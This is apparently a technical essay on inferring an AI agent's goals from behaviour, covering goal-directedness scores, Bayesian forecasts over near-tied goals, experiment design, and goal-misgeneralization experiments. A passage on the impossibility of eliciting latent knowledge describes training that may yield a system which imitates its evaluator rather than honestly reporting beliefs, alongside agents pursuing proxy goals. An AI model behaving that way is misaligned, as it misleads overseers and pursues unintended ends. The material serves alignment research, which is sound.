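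The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time provides 0.19 nats of evidence per decision. Fifty decisions give 9.6 nats, or 13.9 bits, which is odds of about 15,000 to 1 over random choice. That is enough to offset the complexity of a goal that takes about 14 bits to describe. A 20-bit goal would need 72 decisions at the same success rate, or 20 from a mouse that always succeeds, since each of its decisions provides one bit.

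Fitting $\beta$ to the record makes these figures slightly too favourable. An observer who instead averages over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, gets 11.1 bits from 40 successes in 50 decisions, which is 2.8 bits fewer than with the fitted $\beta$. On a short record, fitting can make random behaviour look goal-directed. A mouse that makes five random moves has a 1 in 16 chance of going towards the cheese every time or away from it every time, and either result would give the maximum score.

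The comparison is also only with random choice. The rule "move towards the smell of cheese" would predict the mouse's moves equally well. The 13.9 bits are therefore evidence that the mouse's moves depend on the cheese, but not that the mouse is an agent rather than a device following that rule.

### A goal and its reverse score the same

The mouse has, in effect, three possible goals: to get the cheese, to avoid it, or to be indifferent to it. Indifference scores zero, and the other two always tie because MEG allows $\beta$ to be negative, which means that the agent reliably picks actions that are worse for its goal. An agent with the goal of avoiding the cheese and $\beta = -\ln 2$ gets it 80% of the time, as does an agent with the goal of getting it and $\beta = \ln 2$. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward fits the behaviour in the same way.

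MacDermott and colleagues accept the tie because they want to measure how unlikely the system's performance on a goal is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely by chance as consistent success. They also give a simple correction, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. The mouse would then score 0.19 for getting the cheese and −0.19 for avoiding it. The correction adds an assumption about the planner, namely that an agent does better than chance at what it wants.

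### A means can outscore the end

Suppose a mouse can enter any of three rooms. The left and middle rooms always contain cheese, and the mouse always goes left. If its goal is cheese, either of those rooms satisfies it, so the most random optimal policy enters each half the time. This goal's score is how much better that policy predicts the mouse than guessing uniformly among the three rooms, which is $\ln 3 - \ln 2$, or 0.41 nats. If its goal is to be in the left room, the prediction is perfect and the score is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. An observer who picks the highest-scoring goal would therefore choose the left room, even if the mouse goes there only for the cheese.

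MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version, their theorem on pseudo-terminal goals. It applies when the system's actions provide no further information about the end once the observer knows the state of the means. The highest MEG over all goals about the means is then at least as high as the highest over all goals about the end. To prove this, they turn any goal that scores the end into one that scores the means, by giving each state of the means the average score of the ends it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both goals, so both predict the same behaviour. Other goals about the means may predict the system's actual behaviour better.

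If the condition holds, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes must be at least as goal-directed towards whatever leads to them tomorrow. The observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence, but the score can't show that the agent cares about next week at all.

In all 100 mazes, the cheese is in the same corner, so the agent's final position determines whether it gets the cheese. By the theorem, some goal about position therefore scores at least as high as any goal about cheese. If the cheese's location varied, the final position alone would not determine whether the agent had reached it, so the theorem would not apply. An agent that followed the cheese could then score higher for cheese than for any position.

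### A narrower goal can outscore the true reward

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, the wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The reward is 10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and calculated an optimal policy for each version. The scores below are in nats. Those in the last column are averaged over several runs of the search for the best-fitting goal.

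| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well on an easy task and doing well is weaker evidence of purpose. The score for the best goal stayed high. With four goal squares, the optimal policy still headed consistently for the nearer ones, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard describe this as a general problem of granularity, in which a system directed towards one goal is hard to distinguish from one directed towards a more detailed version of that goal.

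With one goal square, the best goal the search found scored lower than the true reward. If the network can represent the true reward, the maximum score must be at least as high as the true reward's score. The search isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on it.

A length penalty would not lead the observer to choose the true reward in the version with four squares. The gap of 16.5 nats (23.8 bits) comes from a single run, so the narrower goal would have the smaller two-part total even if its description were 20 bits longer, and its lead would grow with every further run. A posterior over goals would also soon put nearly all its weight on the narrower goal. If the agent then started next to one of the farther goal squares, the observer would confidently predict that it would head for the others, although an agent that wanted the true reward should normally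 go to the square beside it.

The error arises because the planner assumes that an agent chooses at random between equally good options. A real policy may have settled on one of them for reasons unrelated to its goal. Orseau and colleagues' planner makes the same assumption, so it also treats a consistent choice between equally good routes as evidence of a narrower goal, which a planner that allowed for habits would not do.

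### How random slips affect the score

The other CliffWorld experiment varied how well the agent performed. At each step, the agent acted at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise followed the optimal policy. MacDermott and colleagues tested nine values of $\epsilon$, and the table gives five of them.

| $\epsilon$ | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
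| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As they expected, both scores fell towards zero as the behaviour became more random. But the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats, when the agent always followed the optimal policy, to only 2.4 nats at $\epsilon = 0.1$, when it still did so nine times out of ten.

This is probably because the two kinds of agent make different mistakes. Under the maximum-entropy model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, whereas this agent was as likely to slip onto the cliff as in any other direction. Fitting $\beta$ matches the agent's average reward, so a few slips onto the cliff would lower $\beta$ and make the predicted behaviour close to random everywhere. A different goal, perhaps one that penalises the cliff less, can then fit much better. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a single run favours a goal that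 the agent was not following by 23.7 nats, or odds of about 20 billion to 1, and more runs would widen this gap.

### What the score depends on

MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer lets the goal refer to. The mouse that succeeds 95% of the time on the left and 65% on the right scores 0.19 nats if the goal may refer only to the cheese. If the goal may also refer to which side the cheese is on, the score rises to 0.27 nats, because a mouse that cares more about cheese on the left would behave this way.

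MacDermott and colleagues describe two extremes. If the observer lets the goal refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out a variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low score means the chosen variables provide little evidence of goal-directedness, but the system may still have a goal.

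The score also holds only for the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first action can have scores that differ by any amount if that action leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing the system under deliberate changes to its environment, as *Discovering Agents* proposes, might distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit the observed situations, but they leave this to future work.

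To calculate MEG, an observer needs a record of past behaviour and the ability to run other policies in the environment to see how well they would do. Running other policies is easy in a simulated grid but may be impossible elsewhere, and the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses more direct signs of persistence, such as whether a model starts again after the block tower it is building falls down. It also counts how many times a model measures a height before settling on an estimate. However, language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect that tendency instead of deliberate effort.

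### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how many goals a policy would serve, whereas MEG depends on how well a single goal fits. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The goal-directedness of $\pi$ is the ratio of its probabilities:

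$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

The numerator averages over reward functions, so it plays the same part as Orseau and colleagues' mixture of goals.

Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. The left door leads to one prize, and the right door leads to a hall where the agent can choose one of three other prizes. A policy specifies a door and a choice in the hall, so there are six policies. If the values of the prizes are random, each of the four prizes is equally likely to be the best. A policy that goes right and takes a particular prize is therefore optimal a quarter of the time, and $G$ is $\tfrac14 \div \tfrac16$, or 1.5. The left-hand prize is also the best a quarter of the time, but three policies go left, differing only in what they would have chosen in the hall. Each gets a third of that quarter, so $G$ is $\tfrac1{12}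 \div \tfrac16$, or 0.5. A policy that keeps more options open has a higher $G$.

Calculating the numerator directly would require enumerating an enormous number of reward functions. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a policy came from a random reward, then $G = p/(1-p)$ by Bayes' rule. Xu and Rivera also use sparse reward functions, which give significant reward to only a few transitions between states. Such functions are quicker to specify, so sparsity is a rough substitute for a short description.

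Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, followed by the number of other states it could reach. Policies generated from rewards tended to stay put less and to be able to reach more states. But with the same tools, they could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary rewards.

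The results were inconclusive in a larger environment, where a simulated taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and changed 70 to 80 of the actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer coherent by one definition. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect something simpler, such as how often a policy stays in the same state.

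Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some copies received a dense training signal based on every token (a word or part of a word), and others received a sparse signal based on only one or ten random tokens. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier on the copies' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The classifier also worked on copies trained with a different set of mathematics problems, with an accuracy above 70% for the dense signal. It placed the ten-token copies between the one-token copies and the every-token copies.

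This experiment shows that the kind of training signal leaves a detectable trace in the network. It is weaker evidence about goal-directedness, because Xu and Rivera assume that a sparse signal produces more goal-directed models and have no independent way to check this. They acknowledge that the classifier may instead be detecting quirks of fine-tuning, and they didn't test it on other types of model. Even a reliable classifier would not identify which goal a model pursues, so it could not predict where the maze agent would go if somebody moved the cheese.

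## What near-tied goals predict in new situations

After 100 mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner, the observer gives T (the corner) a probability of 0.444, C (the cheese) and Y (the yellow object) 0.222 each, and F (food) 0.111. All four goals predict the same behaviour in these mazes. If somebody moves the cheese, the goals' predictions differ, and the forecast depends on the probability of each goal.

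### Why more of the same evidence doesn't help

For any two goals $g$ and $h$ with prior weights $w_g$ and $w_h$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(g \mid B)}{P(h \mid B)} = \frac{w_g}{w_h} \times \frac{P(B \mid g)}{P(B \mid h)}$$

If both goals give the record the same probability, the last factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This is true however long the record is and whichever goal the system has. The odds of T to C therefore stay at 2 to 1, which depends only on the lengths of their descriptions.

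The record does count against goals outside the tied group. Each visit to the top right multiplies the odds against "reach the bottom-left corner" by at least 49, because the visit has a probability of at most 0.02 under that goal and 0.98 under the tied goals. The four tied goals soon share nearly all the probability, still in the ratio 4:2:2:1. The forecasts keep succeeding, which can easily mislead an observer, because the observer still knows no more than at the start about whether the agent wants the corner or the cheese.

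A real record may include a few mazes where the cheese is out of place. If this happens in one maze in 1,000, a record of 100 mazes has about a 90% chance of containing none. But if the record contains one and the agent goes to the cheese, that maze shifts the odds between C and T by a factor of at least 49, more than all the ordinary mazes together can. The observer should therefore count the mazes in which the two goals predict different behaviour, rather than the total number of mazes.

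### Moving the cheese

Suppose the yellow cheese is at the bottom left. T still predicts the top right, while C, Y and F predict the bottom left. In a second maze, the cheese at the bottom left is white and a yellow star is at the bottom right, so Y's prediction now differs from those of C and F. If we ignore the agent's occasional errors, the mixture predictions are as follows.

| Maze | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
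|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese at the bottom left | 0.444 (T) | 0.556 (C, Y, F) | 0 |
| White cheese at the bottom left, yellow star at the bottom right | 0.444 (T) | 0.333 (C, F) | 0.222 (Y) |

The shortest goal, T, is also the most probable, and it predicts that the agent will go to the top right. In the first maze, the agent is more likely to go to another place, which all three weaker goals predict. In the second maze, the weaker goals are split between two places, so the top right is the most likely single destination, although the agent will probably still go somewhere else. An observer who has committed to T gives the top right a probability of 0.98 in both mazes.

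The shortest goal can predict the less likely outcome only if it has less than half of the posterior. With more than half, it outweighs its rivals even if they all predict the other outcome. A one-bit lead is enough to give it more than half against a single rival, but with three rivals it would need a lead of about two bits over each.

The mixture's forecast also depends on the description language. Adding the short word for cheese cuts C to 18 bits and raises the probability of the bottom left in the first maze from 0.556 to 0.826. This is a large change, but an observer who names only the shortest goal would have to reverse the forecast completely.

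One observation in the first maze settles most of the matter. If the agent goes to the bottom left, T falls to about 0.016, even on the assumption that all of T's mistakes would have ended at the cheese:

$$\frac{0.444 \times 0.02}{0.444 \times 0.02 + 0.556 \times 0.98} \approx 0.016$$

If the agent goes to the top right instead, T rises to about 0.975.

After a trip to the bottom left, C and Y each have a probability of 0.394 and F has 0.197. The three goals agreed in this maze too, so their odds are still 2:2:1. C and Y now have the same total description length, so an observer who has to name one goal must break the tie. If the next maze has the white cheese and the yellow star, the mixture gives the bottom left a probability of 0.59 and the bottom right 0.39. An observer who had picked Y would again predict the less likely place.

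### Choosing a test that separates the goals

An observer who can design the next maze would like one that reveals as much as possible about the goal. Let $m$ be a possible maze and $y$ the place where the agent ends up. The expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(m) = H[y \mid m, B] - \sum_g P(g \mid B)\,H[y \mid m, g]$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. The first term measures how unsure the mixture is about what the agent will do. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the goal, which comes only from the agent's errors. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same difference to choose which sets of reward functions to show a human designer, who picks the best one from each set. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to choose the environment in which to watch a demonstrator.

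Without errors, the second term is zero, so the gain for each maze is easy to calculate. The last row of the table adds some white bread near the agent's starting point, on the assumption that an agent with goal F would take the nearest food.

| Maze | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Yellow cheese in its usual corner | 0 bits |
| Yellow cheese at the bottom left | 0.99 bits |
| White cheese at the bottom left, yellow star at the bottom right | 1.53 bits |
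| The same, with white bread near the start | 1.84 bits |

In the last maze, each goal would send the agent to a different place, so one trip would identify the goal and remove all 1.84 bits of the observer's uncertainty. The observer learns less if the agent makes errors. For example, if the agent goes to the wrong one of the two places 2% of the time, the gain from the second maze in the table drops to 0.85 bits.

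An observer who forecasts with the mixture expects a higher log loss in that maze than one who already knows the goal, and the gain also equals this difference. The first observer would therefore learn most from the mazes where the difference is largest.

Without the second term, the observer would pick the maze where the agent's behaviour is hardest to predict, which can be a poor choice. Bajgar and colleagues tried an earlier method that does roughly this, in a 6-by-6 grid with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. No action in the jail makes any difference, so the modelled agent chooses at random there whatever its goal. The method therefore started every demonstration in the jail, which revealed nothing about the goal. Expected information gain avoids this mistake because behaviour in the jail is just as random when the observer knows the goal, so the two terms cancel.

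In the same grid, Bajgar and colleagues' observer had to learn the penalties for three kinds of ground (mud, water and lava) from a simulated expert. Choosing starting points by expected information gain left less uncertainty about the penalties than choosing at random. It also beat random choice in a 7-by-7 grid where every square had a separate random reward. In that grid, choosing starting points where the expert's behaviour was most unpredictable beat random choice at first but then stopped improving. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that by then much of the unpredictability came from the expert's random errors.

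These calculations are only practical in small worlds, because the observer estimates the gain by sampling many goals from the posterior and simulating how an agent with each one would behave in every candidate environment. Like the posterior, the estimate depends on the prior and on which goals are on the list. A maze that separates T from C may not separate C from a goal that is missing from the list.

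An observer who distrusts the prior can plan for the least helpful answer instead. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback with the largest worst-case information gain. In the maze, the observer could count the most goals that each test might leave possible. The yellow cheese at the bottom left may leave three, the white cheese and yellow star may leave two, and the maze with the bread leaves one. This ranking matches the one above but doesn't use probabilities, so a new word for cheese would not change it.

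### How much experiments can reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to identify a reward function. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes no optimal choice in any environment. They argue that this is harmless because the original and changed functions describe the same incentives. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions agree on the best behaviour in the environments observed so far but would disagree in others. T and C are an example, and observing the system in a new environment can help tell them apart.

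In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, so the observer can also infer something about the relative value of the two squares.

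Amin and Singh then suppose that the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, including which square each action leads to. The experimenter first has the agent choose between squares in pairs, testing many pairs in one experiment and keeping the winners until only the best square remains. A similar process of elimination finds the worst. From each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability $\alpha$ and to the best otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent determines the square's value on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter finds this $\alpha$ for all the remaining squares at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

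The number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ squares and precision $\epsilon$. For 100 squares and a precision of 1%, the procedure takes about 21 experiments: seven to find the best square, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. It requires an agent that always acts optimally and an observer who sees what the agent would do from every square. Even then, no experiment can exclude a constant reward function.

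Real experimenters have less freedom. They may be able to add walls to a maze but not to make a step left send the agent to the opposite corner. In such cases, they can pick, at each stage, the environment that would rule out the largest volume of reward functions in the worst case. Amin and Singh prove that this takes at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used just one maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

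### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows what the agent believes about the maze. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers the reverse case, in which the observer knows the agent's utility but not its world model (its beliefs about what causes what). The paper assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. Many models can meet this condition and still make different predictions about a changed environment.

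Utility lies between 0 and 1. For two decisions $d$ and $d^*$, the agent's preference gap in the new environment is the expected utility of $d$ minus that of $d^*$, as the agent estimates them. If the gap is positive under every model that fits the observations, the observer can be sure the agent won't choose $d^*$. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

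Their first theorem covers a change that fixes some variable $Z$ at a value $z$. If the agent has no other information about the case at hand, the agent is weakly predictable exactly when some pair of decisions satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;-\; \Big(P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\Big) > 0$$

Here $Y$ is the utility, and the subscript marks the decision under which the observer measured each quantity in training. The first term is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have. The training data show the result in cases where $Z$ equalled $z$, and the agent might expect no utility in all others. The bracket is the highest expected utility that $d^*$ could have, assuming a perfect result in every case the data don't cover. The observer can rule out $d^*$ only if the worst case for $d$ beats the best case for $d^*$. If no pair satisfies the condition,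 every decision has a model that fits all the observations and under which that decision is best.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The developers want to deploy the system for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The training data don't show how the other 60% of patients would have responded to either treatment if their blood pressure had been at level 1. The expected utility of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and that of treatment 0 from 0.2 to 0.8.

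The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 may be as low as $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 may be as low as $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that produce identical training data but lead to different recommendations, treatment 1 in one case and treatment 0 in the other. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the training patients had blood pressure already at level 1.

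The bounds tighten if the agent is also competent in other environments where somebody has already fixed some of the variables, and loosen if the agent's model is only roughly right. When its probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the two figures fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent knows that something about $Z$ will change but has no information about how, no behavioural record can rule out any decision.

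Bellot and colleagues briefly consider an agent that has learned a proxy for its intended utility. If the proxy is high in at least 90% of the cases where the intended utility is high, the bounds in the medical example are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended utility, both bounds are −1, which makes them uninformative.

Unlike a posterior, such bounds need no prior, which is their main advantage. Applied to the four maze goals, the same approach would rule out the bottom right when the yellow cheese is at the bottom left, apart from errors. It would leave the top right and the bottom left as possibilities, without showing which is more likely. The posterior probability of the bottom left is 0.556, but this number comes entirely from the description lengths. A bound may be enough for an observer who only needs to know that the agent will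 avoid some dangerous action, but someone who has to choose where to wait for the agent needs probabilities and has to defend the prior.

### When training can't separate the goals

A developer training a system faces much the same problem as an observer watching it. The developer rewards behaviour, so two goals that recommend the same behaviour earn the same reward. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this in a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. The two functions diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ scores very badly on $U$.

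The lemma concerns a training procedure that may produce any agent that acts optimally for $U$ in the training situations. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the procedure may produce an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations. This is because an agent that maximises $\tilde U$ everywhere also acts optimally for $U$ throughout training.

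Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in whether an AI will honestly report what it believes. In one of their examples, a system labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the system may learn to give either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. These labels differ only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if the evaluator would err in some situation outside training, a procedure that treats all capable agents alike may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of honestly reporting what it believes. They note that Bellot and colleagues' bounds for proxies apply only where the proxy stays correlated with the intended utility, which Friedl and colleagues' lemma doesn't assume.

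The lemma shows only what may happen and gives no probability for either outcome. Real training procedures find some goals more easily than others, even among agents that do equally well. The observer therefore needs evidence beyond the behaviour in training to settle which goal is more likely, and the same is true when the observer's odds are frozen. For trained networks, the obvious source is experiments on what such networks learn.

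### What trained agents have done

Langosco and colleagues ran the first such experiments to attract wide attention. In their corner maze, the agent did what T predicts. They found the same thing in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced where it went.

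"Run to the right" and "reach the end wall" are themselves near-tied goals, and Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time, as "run to the right" predicts. The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates future reward and guides learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. A test of behaviour alone would not have revealed this mismatch between the critic's estimates and the agent's actions.

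They also used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. The candidate goals were all the accessible squares of a small grid. When a simulated agent kept going to the place where its target used to be, the agent mixture had a loss of 14.1 nats and the device mixture 30, so the path clearly looked goal-directed. When a policy that had memorised one route got lost from a new starting point, the agent mixture had a loss of 72 nats and the device mixture 69, and the probability that the policy was an agent was only 0.07.

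Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels by placing the coin at random, and the agent was far more likely to go for the coin later. In the maze, they varied the cheese's position within a block of squares in the upper right, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the block was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how many of these levels training needs. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores badly on the true goal. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing and that the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most $\alpha$. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that best average, it may stop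 at this one when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

The experiments used three grid worlds, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In the first, the mouse's cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse got its reward for opening chests, and the proxy was to collect keys. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the first and third worlds until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the second world, 1% was enough to prevent this.

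The alternative is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it gets much less reward than it could have. An agent that ignores cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method shows it more of those levels. An agent with the smallest possible worst-case regret can't be pursuing the proxy at the true goal's expense. The regret-based methods all produced agents that went for the cheese in the corner world when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in all three worlds whenever there were any distinguishing levels, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward. When it estimated that reward from experience instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests.

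Distinguishing T from C takes far less evidence when observing the finished agent than when training it. If the agent goes to the cheese in a single maze where the cheese is out of place, the odds between T and C change by a factor of at least 49. Training adjusts the agent only in proportion to the reward it loses, so a mistake in one level out of a hundred has little effect. A developer who knows that 1% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere therefore shouldn't assume that the agent's goal is the cheese. What the agent did in those mazes would be much better evidence.

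Results like these could also provide a better prior than description lengths do. Given the yellow line experiment, for example, an observer of a similar network with similar training might reasonably start with odds that favour colour over shape. But the thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% come from different games and training methods, so it would be rash to assume that any of them applies to a language model.

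### What the activations added

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests an agent's behaviour and examines the inside of its network. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, receives a grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a marked goal square.

In some grids, the model had to pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal square. It did so every time, but that behaviour fits both "reach the goal square" and "reach the goal square and collect keys". The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In other grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate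 keys with progress in games.

Behaviour alone was less helpful in explaining ordinary wrong turns. The model made more of them in larger grids and in grids with more walls. A wrong turn may mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal square, or that it is pursuing it but has misjudged where things are. To investigate, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open floor.

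The best probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. Its map put the goal and the agent roughly in the right place but was much less accurate about the walls. The researchers worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. If the decoded map is what the model believed, those moves are evidence for the goal instead of against it. For an agent with an error rate of 0.1 and one best move out of four, reclassifying a single mistake as a best move makes the behaviour 27 times as probable under that goal.

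Some of these matches are probably accidental, because an open grid often has two best moves out of four, so a wrong move can easily agree with a wrong map. In the densest grids, where only one route connects any two squares, the share was 37.4%. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. The researchers think this is partly because they reduced a blurred location to its most probable square. When they allowed several possible locations for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves, though looser maps would fit somewhat more moves anyway.

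The activations also contained information about the model's next moves. Another probe tried to predict them all at once, without seeing any of the moves already made. Using activations recorded just before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from after the reasoning, it got 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better with the activations from before the reasoning, but it still predicted all five correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

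It remains unclear whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's choices. Replacing activations in every layer at once changed its choices, but only at the positions of the grid text or just before the answer. The map probe also had no label for any possible goal other than the marked goal square, so it could not have shown that the model's goal was the key.

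## How confident the predictions should be

The yellow cheese is at the bottom left for the first time. The mixture assigns a probability of 0.444 to the system going to the top right, while an observer who has committed to T (the corner) assigns 0.98. Scoring the two forecasts shows how much overconfidence worsens a forecast, and how much the mixture's advantage depends on its weights, which come from stipulated description lengths.

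### Scoring the first changed maze

The table gives the log loss of each forecast in nats. It leaves out the agent's occasional errors, so the agent goes to one of two places. The last column is the average of the two losses, weighted by the posterior probabilities, 0.444 and 0.556.

| Forecast | Agent goes to the top right | Agent goes to the cheese | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (0.444 for the top right) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
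| Committed to T (0.98 for the top right) | 0.02 | 3.91 | 2.18 |

An observer who assigned a probability of 100% to the top right would risk an infinite log loss, so squared error is a better measure for that case. Squared error is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability assigned to what happened. Its expected value is 0.247 for the mixture and 0.556 for the observer who is certain of T.

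The mixture was bound to win both comparisons, because the posterior was used both to make its forecast and to average the losses. Under either score, forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they hold. So the result gives observers a reason not to round off the weights only if they already believe them. If T is the goal, the committed forecast has a log loss of 0.02 nats, compared with 0.81 for the mixture. Averaged over many such agents, the committed forecast has the lower log loss if more than about 81% of them go to the top right. In Langosco and colleagues' corner maze, the agent did ignore the cheese, so an observer who had predicted the corner with certainty would have done better than one who hedged.

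That single success doesn't show that 0.98 was the right forecast, since an event with a probability of 0.444 would not be surprising either. To check the weights, an observer would have to train many agents separately on the familiar mazes, move the cheese, and count how many still go to the corner.

### A range instead of a point

The probability of the top right is 0.174 if the language includes the short word for cheese and 0.444 if it doesn't. For an observer with no reason to prefer either language, a range of 0.17 to 0.44 is easier to defend than either figure alone.

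Someone who needs a single number can pick one inside the range. If one of the two languages gives the right weights, a forecast of 0.30 has an expected log loss at most 0.05 nats above the minimum, while the wrong language's forecast adds between 0.16 and 0.20 nats. Committing to T adds 1.49 nats under the original weights, so a mixture with somewhat wrong weights is still much safer than a confident choice. The weights are hard to check because the two languages' forecasts differ so little in expected loss. If 0.444 were the true share of agents that go to the corner, it would take observations of about 15 agents on average to favour 0.444 over 0.174 by 20 to 1.

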